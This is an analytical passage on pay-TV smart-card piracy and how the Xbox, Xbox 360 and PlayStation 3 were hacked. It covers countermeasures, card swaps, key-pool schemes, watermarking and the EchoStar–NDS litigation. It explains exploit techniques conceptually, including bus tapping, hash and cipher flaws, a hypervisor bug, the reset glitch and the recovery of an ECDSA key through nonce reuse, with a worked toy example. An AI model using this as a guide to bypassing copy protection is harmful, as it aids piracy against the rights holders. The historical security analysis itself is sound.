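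The estimates also depend on what counts as a dead card. Keough reports that owners could return a damaged card to the seller for reprogramming or plug it into a device that overrode the damage. A count of the screens that went dark on the Sunday evening will therefore be larger than a count of the cards that never worked again. The editor of a trade magazine estimated that 500,000 people in the United States and Canada were stealing satellite television. If that is roughly right, hundreds of thousands of dead cards would have been a large share of the pirate cards in use.

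Pirates who used a PC to imitate the card were still watching after the attack, according to The Register, because the signal never reached a card it could damage. Next TV's first report, written shortly afterwards, quotes a pirate customer who said a programmer was already testing a version of this method for other people. Next TV's *Black Sunday Fix Is in for DBS Pirates* describes dozens of websites that offered the necessary hardware, software and information later in 2001. The operator of one such site expected the method to work until DirecTV stopped broadcasting for H cards altogether.

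A DirecTV official called Black Sunday "by far our most successful effort", while the spokesman who talked to Keough called such countermeasures "a short-term solution". Both may be right, since a countermeasure could be worthwhile without being permanent. When Keough wrote, a hacked card cost between $150 and $300, and a repair could cost as much again, which made piracy a worse bargain.

Some paying subscribers may also have lost service. One Slashdot commenter claims that almost as many legitimate cards as hacked ones failed, and another says he knew several subscribers whose cards stopped working. The first commenter was a pirate and nobody has confirmed his claim, but any operator that sends a destructive program to all its customers' cards risks disabling legitimate ones.

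DirecTV also pursued the viewers. Its Office of Signal Integrity, which had ten staff and a network of private investigators, took names from the customer records of pirate dealers. It sent these people a letter demanding about $2,400, a promise never to steal the signal again and the surrender of their equipment. The company sued more than a hundred individuals in one year. The magazine editor thought the lawsuits were meant as a message, since no business could afford to pursue 100,000 consumers.

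### Replacing every card

In a card swap, the operator replaces every subscriber's card with one of a new design. This takes much longer than a countermeasure, because the old cards have to keep working until every subscriber has a new one. Until then, the pirates' cards keep working too.

DirecTV began its third swap in April 2002, nearly eight years after launching the service. In Widescreen Review's *DIRECTV To Begin Distribution Of New Generation Access Cards* (2002), the company presents the swap as part of a longstanding plan and says its system was designed for "renewable security". The trade press connected the swap with piracy. Next TV's *Pirate-Hit DirecTV Swaps Cards Again* reports that DirecTV would send more than 15 million cards to more than 10 million customers over six months, and had set up a channel to show them how to change the card. DirecTV's own engineers did much of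 the design, and the company was about to take over its security from NDS.

The previous card, the HU, had gone into new receivers from about early 1999. Hacked versions were appearing on the grey market by January 2001, so it seems to have resisted commercial piracy for roughly two years. BSkyB's series 09 card was broken sooner, with forged activation orders appearing after about seven weeks. BSkyB had apparently issued that card earlier than planned. *Has DSS Been Hacked?*, an article by a hobbyist, claims that half a million pirate cards forced BSkyB to replace series 07 ten months early. The article says BSkyB had an 08 card ready but skipped it because it was so similar to the broken 07. These claims do not come from BSkyB, and the pirate trade had reasons to exaggerate its own size.

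EchoStar, later renamed Dish Network, replaced more than 9 million cards in 2003. It put the cost to itself and its card supplier, NagraStar, at $93 million, according to Next TV's *EchoStar Wins Piracy Case*. That is about $10 per card. At the same price, replacing DirecTV's 15 million cards would have cost around $150 million, although its real costs may have been quite different.

EchoStar treated the failure of its cards as a normal future cost years before it replaced them. From 1996 to 2002 it gradually set money aside for new cards, which led to a disagreement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). *EchoStar Holds 4Q Nos. Due to SEC Talks*, in Multichannel News, reports that the SEC accepted the reserve for cards in receivers that customers had bought, but objected to $17 million in 2001 and $9 million in 2002 for cards in receivers that EchoStar owned and leased out.

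### EchoStar v. NDS

EchoStar blamed the card swap on NDS, which made cards for its competitor DirecTV. NagraStar, a joint venture between EchoStar and the Swiss Kudelski Group, was responsible for EchoStar's cards. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Echostar Satellite, et al v. NDS Group PLC, et al* (2008) gives the background. NDS had suffered a lot of piracy in the late 1990s and hired a well-known hacker, Christopher Tarnovsky, to help fight it. Two other NDS employees reverse-engineered an EchoStar card and wrote a report on its weaknesses. In December 2000, somebody using an alias published on the internet a method for hacking EchoStar's cards.

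EchoStar sued in 2003 and alleged that NDS was behind the publication. It asked for about $185 million in damages and lost profits, $823 million of NDS's gains, and up to $1 billion in statutory damages. At the 2008 trial, NDS engineers agreed they had taken the card apart but denied leaking anything. NDS also pointed out that information on hacking EchoStar had been online since 1996, and that EchoStar had warned investors in the late 1990s that it might have to replace its cards.

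The jury found that NDS was not responsible for the publication, but that it had broken the federal Communications Act and California's penal code in a separate incident. In November 2000, Tarnovsky, with his supervisor present, had tried a piracy method from the internet and received EchoStar's signal without permission. For this the jury awarded actual damages of $45.69, which Next TV describes as the cost of one smart card, and $1,500 in statutory damages. The judge also prohibited NDS from doing it again.

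Each side claimed victory, and the judge ordered each to pay part of the other's legal fees. The Ninth Circuit disagreed in *EchoStar Satellite Corporation v. NDS Group PLC* (2010). It held that the case had been about the massive breach of EchoStar's security, that NDS had won on that question, and that the test was incidental. It awarded NDS $17.9 million in fees and EchoStar nothing. In January 2012 the Supreme Court refused to hear EchoStar's challenge (Advanced Television, *Supreme Court win for NDS*, 2012). Two months later EchoStar paid $18.9 million, including costs and interest (Next TV, *EchoStar Pays NDS $18.9M To Resolve Hacking Litigation*).

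The source of the publication remains unknown, but the case establishes that a card maker had the staff and equipment to take a competitor's card apart, and did so. A designer who thinks only of hobbyists and criminal gangs would miss an opponent like this. The method had also been public for at least two years before EchoStar replaced its cards.

### Replacing only a few cards

Kuhn's slides describe a scheme that would make most swaps unnecessary. An operator regularly sends its cards a new session key, which they need to recover control words. If all cards use the same key to receive it, a pirate who opens one card can receive every later session key. Kuhn proposed giving the cards overlapping sets of keys, so that the operator could stop using the stolen ones and still reach nearly every subscriber.

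An operator could build a table of keys with L rows and K keys in each row, and give every card one key from each row, chosen at random. In Kuhn's main example L is 10 and K is 30, so the table has 300 keys and each card holds ten. Until a key leaks, the operator can encrypt the session key with each of the 30 keys in a single row, and every card can read one of the 30 copies. After pirates have opened some cards, the operator encrypts the session key with every key the pirates have not found. A genuine card can still read it if at least one of its ten keys is safe, so only cards whose ten keys have all leaked need replacing.

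The share of such cards follows in three steps. Take one key on a genuine card. The chance that a particular opened card does not contain the same key is 1 − 1/K. The chance that none of C opened cards contains it is (1 − 1/K)^C, so the chance that it has leaked is 1 − (1 − 1/K)^C. The card needs replacement only if this has happened to all L of its keys, and the share is therefore

(1 − (1 − 1/K)^C)^L.

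With 20 opened cards, the chance that a given key has leaked is about 49%. The chance that all ten keys on a card have leaked is 0.49 to the tenth power, or about 0.08%. An operator with EchoStar's 9 million cards would therefore have to replace about 7,500 of them. At $10 each, that would cost $75,000 instead of $93 million.

The protection weakens quickly as pirates open more cards:

| Cards opened (C) | Chance that one given key has leaked | Genuine cards to replace | Out of 9 million |
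|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 0.08% | about 7,500 |
| 40 | 74% | 5% | about 460,000 |
| 60 | 87% | 25% | about 2.2 million |
| 100 | 97% | 71% | about 6.4 million |

Opening three times as many cards leads to about 300 times as many replacements. Sixty cards is not many for a commercial pirate who has already learnt to open one, since later cards take less work than the first. The operator can respond by enlarging the table from 30 keys per row to 100, so that sixty opened cards would again affect fewer than one genuine card in a thousand. But the operator may then have to send several hundred encrypted copies of each session key, and the channel to the cards has limited capacity.

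The scheme also requires the operator to know which keys the pirates have. The operator can find out by buying and examining pirate devices, but it will not learn of keys that a pirate holds in reserve. The scheme does not prevent card sharing either.

### Pairing the card with its receiver

Pairing makes card sharing harder, because a paired card is useful in only one receiver. The card and a chip in the receiver share a key that no other receiver has. The card encrypts each control word with this key, and the receiver's chip decrypts it internally. Someone who taps the line between card and receiver gets only the encrypted control word, which other receivers can't decrypt.

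Once a card is paired with a receiver, an attacker has to get the control word or the pairing key out of the receiver's chip. Pairing therefore moves part of the secret from a card that costs $10 to replace into a much more expensive box, which loses some of the advantage of using cards. It also stops subscribers from moving a card to another receiver without the operator's authorisation. An attacker who gets the control word out of a single receiver can still share it.

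Cardless systems go a step further and do without the card. A protected area in the receiver's main chip holds the keys and runs the conditional-access software, so there is no card to repaint, reprogram or lend, and no line between card and receiver to tap. The operator can renew the software and many of the keys by download, which costs less than mailing new cards. A download may not fix a fault in the chip itself, though, and the operator then has to replace receivers, which costs more than replacing cards.

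### Pirates who copy the picture

Every receiver has to produce a picture that people can see. A pirate with a single paid subscription can record that picture as it leaves the receiver, or as a last resort film the screen, and send it over the internet to viewers who have no card or receiver. This is called restreaming. It requires no secret from the card, so even a perfectly secure card would not prevent it.

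Restreaming a high-definition picture takes several million bits a second, while sharing a VideoCrypt card took 24, so restreaming became practical once households and pirates had fast connections. It was also easier for the pirates' customers, who no longer needed a dish, a programmed card or any understanding of either.

The operator's best clue to the source of a pirate stream is a watermark in the picture, which viewers do not notice and which differs for each subscriber. The operator looks for pirate streams, reads the watermark and cuts off the account each stream comes from. For internet television, one way to watermark the picture is to prepare two slightly different versions, A and B, of each short segment of a programme and send each subscriber a different sequence of As and Bs. Twenty-four segments allow 2^24 sequences, or nearly 17 million, which is more than enough for most operators.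 If each segment lasts ten seconds, the operator can in principle identify the account after four minutes, early enough to cut off the stream during a football match.

Satellite operators have more trouble with this because every dish receives the same signal, so the receiver has to add the mark, and its owner may try to stop it. Pirates can also take out several subscriptions and switch between them from segment to segment, so that the sequence matches none of their accounts. Longer sequences make such mixtures traceable again but take longer to read.

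In his slides, Kuhn recommends a similar defence for delayed card sharing, in case the control words identify the card's owner. He calls it a "voter", presumably a program that compares several subscribers' files and keeps what most of the files share.

Tracing lets the operator find one customer among millions and cut off their service, but it does not keep any secret from the owner. The pirate needs a new subscription each time he is cut off, and his own customers may miss part of a match while he arranges it.

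### Kuhn's lessons

Kuhn's slides close with six lessons from pay-TV piracy, one of which is that the smart-card chips of the time were unsuitable for holding global secrets. VideoCrypt is the obvious example, but the key-pool scheme shows that the lesson is about system design as much as chips, because the same chip is much more useful when opening it exposes only ten keys out of 300.

The fourth lesson is about obscure code and custom processors, which Kuhn wanted to replace with more flexible key management. He cited Kerckhoffs' principle, the old rule that a system should remain secure when the enemy knows everything about it except the keys. Black Sunday is a partial exception. DirecTV's program stayed on pirate cards for months after the hackers had understood it, because the receivers would not show a picture without it.

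Fifth, an operator must continuously watch the pirate market and analyse the devices on sale. DirecTV studied captured cards before it designed a signal against them, and the key-pool scheme would not work without this knowledge. NDS's test in November 2000 shows what such research can lead to when it targets a competitor's system.

Kuhn's remaining lesson is that designers must plan from the start for routine recovery through countermeasures, new keys and replacement of the security module. EchoStar had been saving for new cards since 1996, and DirecTV could reprogram its receivers by satellite to reject old cards.

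## How were the Xbox, Xbox 360 and PlayStation 3 opened by their owners?

Most disc consoles before the Xbox checked the disc but not the program on it, so an owner who got past the disc check could run any program. Sony's first PlayStation, released in 1994, checked for a signal that the factory pressed into the disc near its centre and that ordinary CD writers could not reproduce. Owners got round this with a modchip, a small processor soldered to the main board that supplied the expected signal whatever disc was in the drive. According to Prado's *Breaking the console*, dozens of designs appeared within a year of the launch. Players could also get round the check without a chip, by starting a genuine disc and swapping in a copy after the check. The PlayStation 2 had a stricter disc check, but modchips defeated that too.

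### The Xbox's hidden boot code

Microsoft put together the Xbox of 2001 in under two years, mostly from PC parts. Without protection, it would have been a cheap PC that Microsoft sold at a loss. Michael Steil belonged to the Xbox Linux Project, a volunteer group that wanted to run the free operating system Linux on the console. His paper *17 Mistakes Microsoft Made in the Xbox Security System* (2005) lists three things Microsoft wanted to prevent: Linux, unlicensed software and copied games. Microsoft used a single mechanism, a secure-boot chain, against all three.

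The kernel, which is the core of the operating system, was in a flash memory chip that an owner could replace or rewrite. The processor therefore had to start somewhere else. Microsoft put a boot ROM of only 512 bytes into the southbridge, a chip that connects the processor to slower parts such as the hard disk. The processor itself would have been a safer place, but Microsoft would have had to order a custom one. The console started as follows:

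1. The processor read its first instructions from the hidden boot ROM.
2. This code set up the memory and other hardware by following a list of simple commands in the flash chip.
3. It decrypted a second, larger loader from the flash chip with a secret key, and compared four bytes at the end of the result with a fixed value.
4. If they matched, the second loader decrypted and checked the kernel.
5. The kernel checked Microsoft's signature on each game, and whether the game was on the right kind of disc.

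A proper signature check did not fit into 512 bytes, so step 3 relied on the secret key and the four bytes. Every Xbox had the same key, so it was a global secret like VideoCrypt's.

Huang (2002), in *Keeping Secrets in Hardware*, describes how he obtained the hidden code as a doctoral student at MIT. He first read out the flash chip and found what looked like boot code where the processor should start, but it decrypted nothing sensible. When he overwrote it, the console still started, so the real code had to be somewhere else. Huang took the false code for a decoy. Steil's explanation is that Microsoft's build tools accidentally copied an old version of the hidden code into the flash chip. He thinks Microsoft was lucky that the tools did not copy the current version.

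The processor fetched the hidden code from the southbridge over unencrypted connections on the main board, so Huang could record it there instead of stripping away six or seven layers of metal and reading the ROM with an electron microscope. According to a former Microsoft employee whom Steil cites, the developers thought the southbridge connection was too fast for anyone to tap. Commercial instruments that could do it cost more than $25,000. Huang designed his own circuit board for about $50, connected it to equipment from his thesis work and recorded the traffic, all in three weeks of spare time. He then tried each run of sixteen bytes in the recording as the key until the decrypted result no longer looked random.

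The four-byte check was worthless because Microsoft had encrypted the loader with RC4, a cipher that produces a stream of key bytes and combines each one with a single byte of the data. Changing one byte of the encrypted loader therefore changes only that byte of the decrypted loader, and the last four bytes still come out right. The old version left in the flash chip used a different cipher, RC5. According to Steil, a change there would have spoiled everything after it, so the check would have worked. Microsoft had apparently switched ciphers without noticing that the check depended on changes spreading to the last four bytes.

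Anyone with the key could now replace the second loader with one that altered the kernel to accept copied discs and unsigned programs, as Xbox modchips did. Modchip makers also benefited from a factory shortcut. Microsoft soldered in blank flash chips and let each new console start from an external chip that filled them. Every Xbox could still start this way, so a modchip only had to make the flash chip appear empty. Owners could fit some modchips within minutes, without soldering.

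### A weak hash in the revised Xbox

Microsoft responded with a new southbridge that had a different key and an additional hash, and it scrapped thousands of the old chips. Steil's slides quote a message, apparently from the supplier, about writing off the stock made obsolete "by way of the MIT hacker".

Since the boot ROM had only a few bytes left, Microsoft used a very short cipher, the Tiny Encryption Algorithm (TEA), as the hash. A designer can turn a cipher into a hash by feeding it each piece of the program as a key. But every TEA key has three others that produce exactly the same results, so someone can swap a piece of the program for an equivalent without changing the hash. Such a swap could redirect a jump in the second loader to the owner's code, and the forged loader would still pass the check. The cryptographers John Kelsey, Bruce Schneier and David Wagner had published this weakness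 in 1996, and Steil's group read in Schneier's textbook that nobody should use TEA as a hash.

To study the new hash, the Linux hobbyists first had to extract the new hidden code from the boot ROM. They did so within days of obtaining revised consoles, using a feature that the processor had inherited from the PCs of the 1980s. The feature forces one binary digit of every memory address to zero. When the hobbyists activated it, the processor started at an address outside the boot ROM and ran their own program from the flash chip. The boot ROM was still readable, so the program could copy the hidden code.

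Microsoft had left another flaw in place, so they did not need to exploit the weak hash. When the check in step 3 failed, the hidden code was supposed to stop the processor by running past the last address in memory. AMD's processors halt at that point, but Intel's continue from address zero, and Microsoft had switched from AMD to Intel late in development. A hacker called visor used the commands from step 2, which nothing verified, to put an instruction at address zero. He then made the check fail, and the console ran his code instead of stopping. The attack required no key. Visor found the flaw only weeks after Microsoft had revised the chip. Microsoft did not pay to replace the chips again, so the flaw remained in every later Xbox.

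### Genuine games with altered saved files

Owners could also take over an Xbox without opening it. Several games, including *MechAssault* and *007: Agent Under Fire*, did not check the length of text such as the player's name when they loaded a saved game. An overlong name could cause a buffer overflow, as reportedly happened on DirecTV's H card, and make the game run the owner's code. The chain of checks did not stop this attack because the game was genuine and its signature was valid. All Xbox games ran with kernel privileges, probably because this was slightly faster, so a flaw in one game gave control of the whole machine.

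The hobbyists did not want to load a saved game every time they used Linux, so they looked at the Dashboard, the menu program on the hard disk. It checked every file it loaded against stored hashes except two fonts, and its font-handling code had a bug. Once an altered saved game had replaced the fonts, the console ran the owner's code whenever it started without a game in the drive.

Microsoft issued a corrected Dashboard, and owners reinstalled the old version. Microsoft then barred the old version from running on newer consoles, but owners found a second Microsoft program with the same bug and renamed it. When Microsoft barred that too, owners found the bug in a third program, which came on every game disc with online play. Microsoft could not bar this one without breaking the games.

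### Steil's seventeen mistakes

Steil sorts his list into eight mistakes of design, six of implementation and three of policy. The first is about money, which explains why Microsoft kept the boot ROM out of the processor and why it did not replace the southbridge a second time. Another is the hurried repair after Huang's discovery. Steil thinks Microsoft should have waited two months and audited the whole system, because it would then have found visor's flaw before making new chips. Some of the people who worked on the security system were interns, and he blames inexperience for several failures, such as not reading the processor's manual and not retesting the security code after the switch to Intel.

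Steil also blames Microsoft for using one lock against Linux users, people who wrote unlicensed software and people who copied games, which gave them all a reason to attack the lock together. His group had a working saved-game attack in January 2003 and contacted Microsoft, hoping to keep the flaws quiet in return for a way to run Linux. Microsoft ignored them. In July they published the attack, but disguised how it worked and restricted it to running Linux. They expected people who wanted copied games to get past these protections eventually.

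Pay-TV operators benefited from protections that lasted only a year or two, and an obstacle that experts can overcome may still deter other owners. Steil therefore overstates his case when he writes that security is either effective or not, and that obstacles that merely slow hackers down are useless.

### The Xbox 360's hypervisor and checked memory

For the Xbox 360 of 2005, Microsoft had IBM build a custom processor with the boot ROM inside it. The boot ROM checks a public-key signature on the next loader, according to *Reset Glitch Hack* on the hobbyist wiki Free60. That loader turns on a circuit in the processor that encrypts data on its way to main memory. Tapping the connections on the main board, as Huang did on the original Xbox, therefore doesn't expose the boot ROM and reveals the console's programs only in encrypted form.

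A 256-kilobyte hypervisor controls what the processor may execute. Games and the kernel can make memory executable only through the hypervisor, which loads a program only after checking its signature. The hypervisor also never lets a piece of memory be writable and executable at once. An attacker who takes over a game through a saved file can therefore alter the game's data, but can't simply add new instructions, as was possible on the first Xbox.

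icode4.coffee's *Hacking the Xbox 360 Hypervisor Part 1*, by a security engineer who spent years studying the console, describes how it protects its memory. The processor can store data there unencrypted, encrypted, or encrypted and checked. It picks new random keys at every start, so encrypted data from one session are useless in the next. For checked memory, it also calculates a two-byte checksum for every 128 bytes of data, and keeps the checksums in a small memory of its own inside the chip. If somebody has altered the data in the meantime, the checksum no longer matches and the processor stops.

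The small memory holds 64 kilobytes, enough for 32,768 checksums. These cover 4 megabytes, or less than 1% of the console's 512 megabytes. Microsoft used checked memory only for the hypervisor and its data. The kernel and the games were encrypted but not checked.

### Altered disc drives

Owners who only wanted to play copied games did not need to defeat the hypervisor. An exact copy of a game has the same valid signature as the original, so the console sends the disc drive a challenge to tell an original disc from a copy. Hackers replaced the drive's own software with a version that gave the right answers for copied discs as well. The hypervisor then started the game, as Microsoft had intended, because the game was unaltered and had a valid signature.

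Hacking the drives bypassed the protected part completely but did not let owners run their own programs, so the hacker group fail0verflow had little interest in it. In *Console Hacking 2010, PS3 Epic Fail* (2010), the transcript of the group's talk at the Chaos Communication Congress, one speaker calls the drives "completely hacked" but still describes the Xbox 360's security system as really good.

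### A bug in the hypervisor

In about October 2006 Microsoft released a version of the hypervisor with a serious bug, which became known as the King Kong exploit. The kernel requests services from the hypervisor by number. The hypervisor checks that the number is in a table, then looks it up to find the right routine. In the faulty version, the check for numbers that were too high used only the lower half of the number, while the lookup used all of it. An attacker could send a number whose lower half passed the check and whose upper half directed the lookup to unprotected memory, where the attacker could leave the address of a routine for the hypervisor to run.

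icode4.coffee suspects that nobody at Microsoft wrote this bug. The lookup had been safe in earlier versions because it discarded the upper half of the number, and a compiler, the tool that translates source code into machine instructions, may have changed this while optimising the program. The attack got past an incomplete check. It also put secrets within reach, because the hypervisor can read the fuses that hold the console's own keys.

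Microsoft fixed the bug. Hackers later found a way to load the faulty version again, using a debugging connection and an auxiliary chip's software, which the secure-boot chain did not verify. Prado reports that Microsoft blocked this method too, with an update that strengthened the console's protection against old software.

### The reset glitch

In 2011 two hackers, GliGli and Tiros, attacked the signature chain electrically. A signal on the processor's reset line normally restarts it, but GliGli found that a very short signal can instead make the processor execute some instructions wrongly, as PT SWARM's *Xbox 360 security in details* explains. The two hackers slowed the processor down to make the timing easier, then sent the short signal just as a loader was comparing the hash of the next loader with the expected value. If this worked, the processor carried on as though the two had matched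 and started a modified loader.

According to Free60, about one glitch attempt in four succeeded, and starting the console could take a few minutes. An owner can put up with this because a failed attempt only wastes time. If each attempt has a 25% chance, ten attempts produce at least one success about 94% of the time. The glitch skipped a check whose design was sound, without exposing a secret or forging a signature.

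Microsoft could not fix this break with a software update. *Xbox 360 Reset Glitch Hack*, the developers' account of it, explains that the first loader after the boot ROM does not check the fuses that mark old software as withdrawn, so an owner could go back to an old loader with a valid signature, whatever updates Microsoft had released since. Only later hardware revisions addressed the problem, and Hackaday's *A Robust Guide To The Xbox 360 Glitch Hack* (2024) mentions many versions of the hack for different models. The break was repeatable, but somebody had to open each console and fit a circuit.

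### A software-only exploit, twenty years on

Until 2025, everyone who hacked an Xbox 360 had to open it. That year the engineer behind icode4.coffee published Bad Update, an exploit that runs entirely in software. The engineer's *Hacking the Xbox 360 Hypervisor Part 2* explains that the exploit starts from a flaw in how a skateboarding game reads saved games. Getting from the game to the hypervisor was the difficult part. The hypervisor had grown from 65 services at launch to 120, but the engineer reviewed them and found no simple bug.

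The exploit attacks the memory that Microsoft encrypted but did not check. An attacker can overwrite this memory indirectly, but normally does not know what to write, because the processor will decrypt arbitrary data into nonsense. How a given piece of data is encrypted at a given address depends on the session key and one other number, which has only 1,024 possible values. Microsoft had given game developers a way to store their own data in encrypted memory. The engineer used this feature to have the console encrypt the attack code, then kept reloading the target until the console happened to use the same number again. The processor then decrypted the planted data into working instructions.

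This gave control of the kernel. To reach the hypervisor, the engineer collected about 85 old system updates, which contained about 25 small programs that were signed by Microsoft and run with the hypervisor's privileges. Most of the hypervisor's code never relied on data from encrypted memory, presumably because Microsoft knew that an attacker could alter that data. One of the small programs did rely on it, which gave the engineer a way into the hypervisor.

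The engineer bypassed the strongest protection through memory that had only the weaker one, without learning the encryption key, forging a signature or defeating a checksum. The exploit came years after Microsoft had stopped selling the console and nearly fifteen years after the engineer first examined the hypervisor's services.

### Sony removes Linux from the PlayStation 3

The PlayStation 3, released in 2006, let owners install Linux through a feature called OtherOS. A hypervisor kept Linux separate from the protected parts of the console and blocked its access to most of the graphics hardware. Some owners found a way around the graphics restriction, which Sony closed off with an update. According to fail0verflow, there was little other interest in breaking the console at that stage.

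In 2009 Sony released a smaller model, the Slim, without OtherOS, and said it wanted to save money. The group later ran Linux on the Slim without large changes, so the hardware was not an obstacle. A few months after the release, George Hotz (geohot) attacked the hypervisor on an older console from within Linux. When Linux gives back a piece of memory, the hypervisor deletes the entry that allows Linux to use it. Hotz disturbed the memory connection at the moment of deletion, so the entry survived. If the hypervisor then happened to use the same memory for a new table of access permissions, Linux could rewrite the table and give itself access to everything.

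The speakers called this a rather academic hack. It was unreliable and required awkward hardware, and even people who succeeded did not know what to do with the result. Sony nonetheless responded in 2010 with an update that removed OtherOS from the older consoles too, so owners who installed it could no longer run Linux. The speakers believed that the removal turned many capable hackers against Sony, though this does not prove that it determined when the console's security was broken.

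A commercial device called PSJailbreak later appeared, and many clones followed. An owner plugged it into a USB port, where it imitated several USB devices at once and exploited a bug in how the PlayStation 3's operating system read the devices' descriptions. This gave the owner control of the operating system, but not of the hypervisor or of a separate security processor that Sony used for decryption.

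On the PlayStation 3, control of the operating system was enough to play copied games. Its hypervisor made memory executable on request, whether or not the code in it was signed, while the Xbox 360's hypervisor requires a signature before any code can run. PlayStation 3 owners copied a game to the hard disk and altered the operating system to start it from there. This bypassed the best-protected parts of the console, which had no role in preventing it.

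Sony fixed the USB bug, so owners looked for a way to reinstall older software. The method they found did depend on an exposed secret this time. Sony's repair centres had a device that put a console into service mode, and the console authenticated the device with a secret key. Hackers already controlled the operating system, so they could read this key out of the console and build their own devices. A signed service program had also leaked, and it did not block the installation of older software.

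### From the operating system to the signing keys

Fail0verflow wanted a console that would start Linux without a USB device. *Console Hacking 2010* (bushing, marcan and colleagues, 2010) describes the chain of programs that would have to accept their code. Sony encrypted them all so that nobody could look for bugs in them. But the security processor decrypted any Sony program that the operating system gave it, and the group controlled the operating system, so they could read most of Sony's code without knowing any of the keys.

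In this code they found a bug in the loaders, the programs that decrypt and check the next stage. Sony had added a list of withdrawn software to keep old, broken software from running. Each loader copied this list into its protected memory before verifying it, and took the list's length from the list itself without checking that length. An overlong list overwrote the loader's instructions with the group's code, which then ran inside the security processor and read out the decryption keys.

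With these keys the group could decrypt the headers of Sony's program files, which contain the signatures. They could not yet sign anything, because Sony held the signing keys. But the signatures contained enough information to calculate several of those keys.

### Two signatures with the same secret number

Sony used a standard public-key signature method called ECDSA. The signer first reduces the program to a number h with a public hash function, and chooses a secret number k, which has to be new for every signature. From k the signer calculates a number r on an elliptic curve, in a way that nobody knows how to reverse. With the private key d, the signer then calculates

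s = (h + d·r)/k mod n,

where n is a large prime number that everyone knows. The signature consists of r and s. Dividing by k modulo n means finding the number that gives the right remainder when multiplied by k.

An outsider knows h, r, s and n. One signature gives one equation with two unknowns, k and d, and so does not determine either of them. A second signature normally doesn't help, because it adds another unknown, its own k. But if the signer uses the same k twice, r is also the same, and the two signatures are

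s1 = (h1 + d·r)/k and s2 = (h2 + d·r)/k.

Subtracting one from the other removes the private key and leaves s1 − s2 = (h1 − h2)/k. Therefore

k = (h1 − h2)/(s1 − s2),

and the first signature then gives

d = (s1·k − h1)/r.

Suppose the calculation is done modulo 23, with private key d = 7 and r = 9 taken as given, and the signer uses k = 5 for two programs with hashes h1 = 4 and h2 = 11. Then d·r is 63, which leaves 17 when divided by 23. For the first program, h1 + d·r is 4 + 17 = 21, so s1 = 18, because 18 × 5 = 90, which also leaves 21. For the second program, h2 + d·r is 11 + 17 = 28, which leaves 5, so s2 = 1, because 1 × 5 = 5.

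An attacker who sees only the hashes and signatures first subtracts h2 from h1, which gives −7, or 16 modulo 23, and s2 from s1, which gives 17. Dividing 16 by 17 gives k = 5, because 17 × 5 = 85, which leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 23. Next, s1·k − h1 is 90 − 4 = 86, which leaves 17. Dividing 17 by r = 9 gives the private key, d = 7, because 9 × 7 = 63, which also leaves 17.

Real keys are much larger, but the calculation takes the same few steps. The mistake is also easy to spot, since two signatures with the same k have the same r. VideoCrypt's identity check failed in a similar way if a card reused its random number. Prado writes that Sony used one fixed number in every signature, while a comment quoted in a newsgroup thread begun by Grieu (2011) suggests that each type of loader had its own fixed number. In either case, two signatures made with the same key are enough to recover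 it.

Engadget's *Hackers obtain PS3 private cryptography key due to epic programming fail* (2010) reported on the day of the talk that the group had got the console to reveal its private key. That is slightly misleading, because the console never contained the key. Sony had exposed it through the signatures it shipped with its software. No improvement to the console's tamper resistance would have fixed this, although better encryption of the program files might have hidden the signatures for longer.

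At the time of the talk, the group lacked the keys for games and for the hypervisor, because they had not yet decrypted the relevant loaders. Days later Hotz published what SiliconANGLE's *Cryptography fail for Sony Playstation 3* (2011) calls the root key, which let anyone sign code that looked as if it came from Sony. Sony sued him and later settled. Sony could not easily withdraw the key, because the console accepts it at a stage that updates do not change. By then, according to bushing and colleagues, people had bought more than 35 million PlayStation 3s.

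## Why did the Xbox One hold for twelve years when other recent consoles did not?

Microsoft released the Xbox One in November 2013, and nobody publicly broke its boot ROM until March 2026, more than five years after the company stopped making the console. The boot ROM of Nintendo's Switch, released in 2017, lasted about a year. Hackers have also repeatedly broken into the PlayStation 4 and 5, although only on consoles running particular versions of Sony's software. Low demand may partly explain the difference, since many Xbox One games were also available on the PC. But Microsoft had also learnt from its two earlier consoles, and it designed the Xbox One so that the company could fix most mistakes after selling the machine.

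### One trusted chip

*Guarding Against Physical Attacks* (Chen, 2019), a talk by a Microsoft security engineer, describes how the company prepared for attacks on the hardware itself. Microsoft built a custom main chip with the processor maker AMD and assumed that an owner could alter anything the chip read from flash memory, the hard disk or even working memory. Attacks on its earlier consoles supported this assumption. Huang had recorded the first Xbox's boot code as it crossed the main board, and Xbox 360 owners had needed only a disc drive with altered software to play copied games.

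3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), a firmware company's notes on a version of the talk, further explains why Microsoft trusted the main chip and nothing outside it. An owner can attach a device to any connection on the main board and imitate the part at the other end. The circuits inside the main chip are so small that changing them would be much harder and would cost more than it was worth.

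According to 3mdeb, Microsoft wanted an attack to cost more than ten games, or about $600. The figure comes from a listener's notes, but it fits the rest of the design. Microsoft assumed that owners would not spend thousands of dollars on laboratory tools to avoid paying for games, and it did not try to stop someone with a semiconductor laboratory. The comparison with games suggests that Microsoft was thinking of the cost per console. If so, a first break costing $5,000 would be a disaster if it led to a $30 modchip, while even a million-dollar break would matter little as long as every later owner still had to spend $600.

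### Keys that only some code can use

The main chip contains a small separate processor for security. Apparently, only code running on this processor can use the console's keys, according to Xbox One Research's *Platform Security processor (AMD PSP)*, a hobbyist wiki page. When the console opens a game, the operating system seems to send the game file's header to the security processor, which decrypts that file's key and sends it back. An attacker who controlled the operating system could then obtain keys to individual games, but not the key that protects them all.

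Microsoft also limited when the security processor can use each key. All consoles share one secret key for the first loader, but 3mdeb reports that only the boot ROM can use it. Each later stage has the keys it needs, and those keys are no longer available when the next stage begins. On the PlayStation 3, by contrast, hackers who controlled the operating system could get the security processor to decrypt most of Sony's code.

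Keys also change between software versions. RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), the abstract of the conference talk that revealed the boot ROM break, describes a "morphing key tree" that connects them. Breaking one version of the console's software does not by itself let someone decrypt or run later updates and games.

Two other measures protect the software in memory and on the disk. The main chip decrypts a game, then encrypts it again with a different key before storing it in working memory. The Xbox 360 had also encrypted its working memory. The system software on the disk is a set of read-only files that the console checks and an update replaces completely. Restarting the console removes any change an owner has made to the running system. On the first Xbox, owners had kept control after a restart by leaving altered fonts on the hard disk.

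### What hackers got out of one compartment in 2024

A hypervisor divides the Xbox One's software into compartments. According to Xbox One Research, one operating system controls the hardware and others run above it, one for apps and one for games. A flaw in an app should therefore give an attacker access to only the app compartment.

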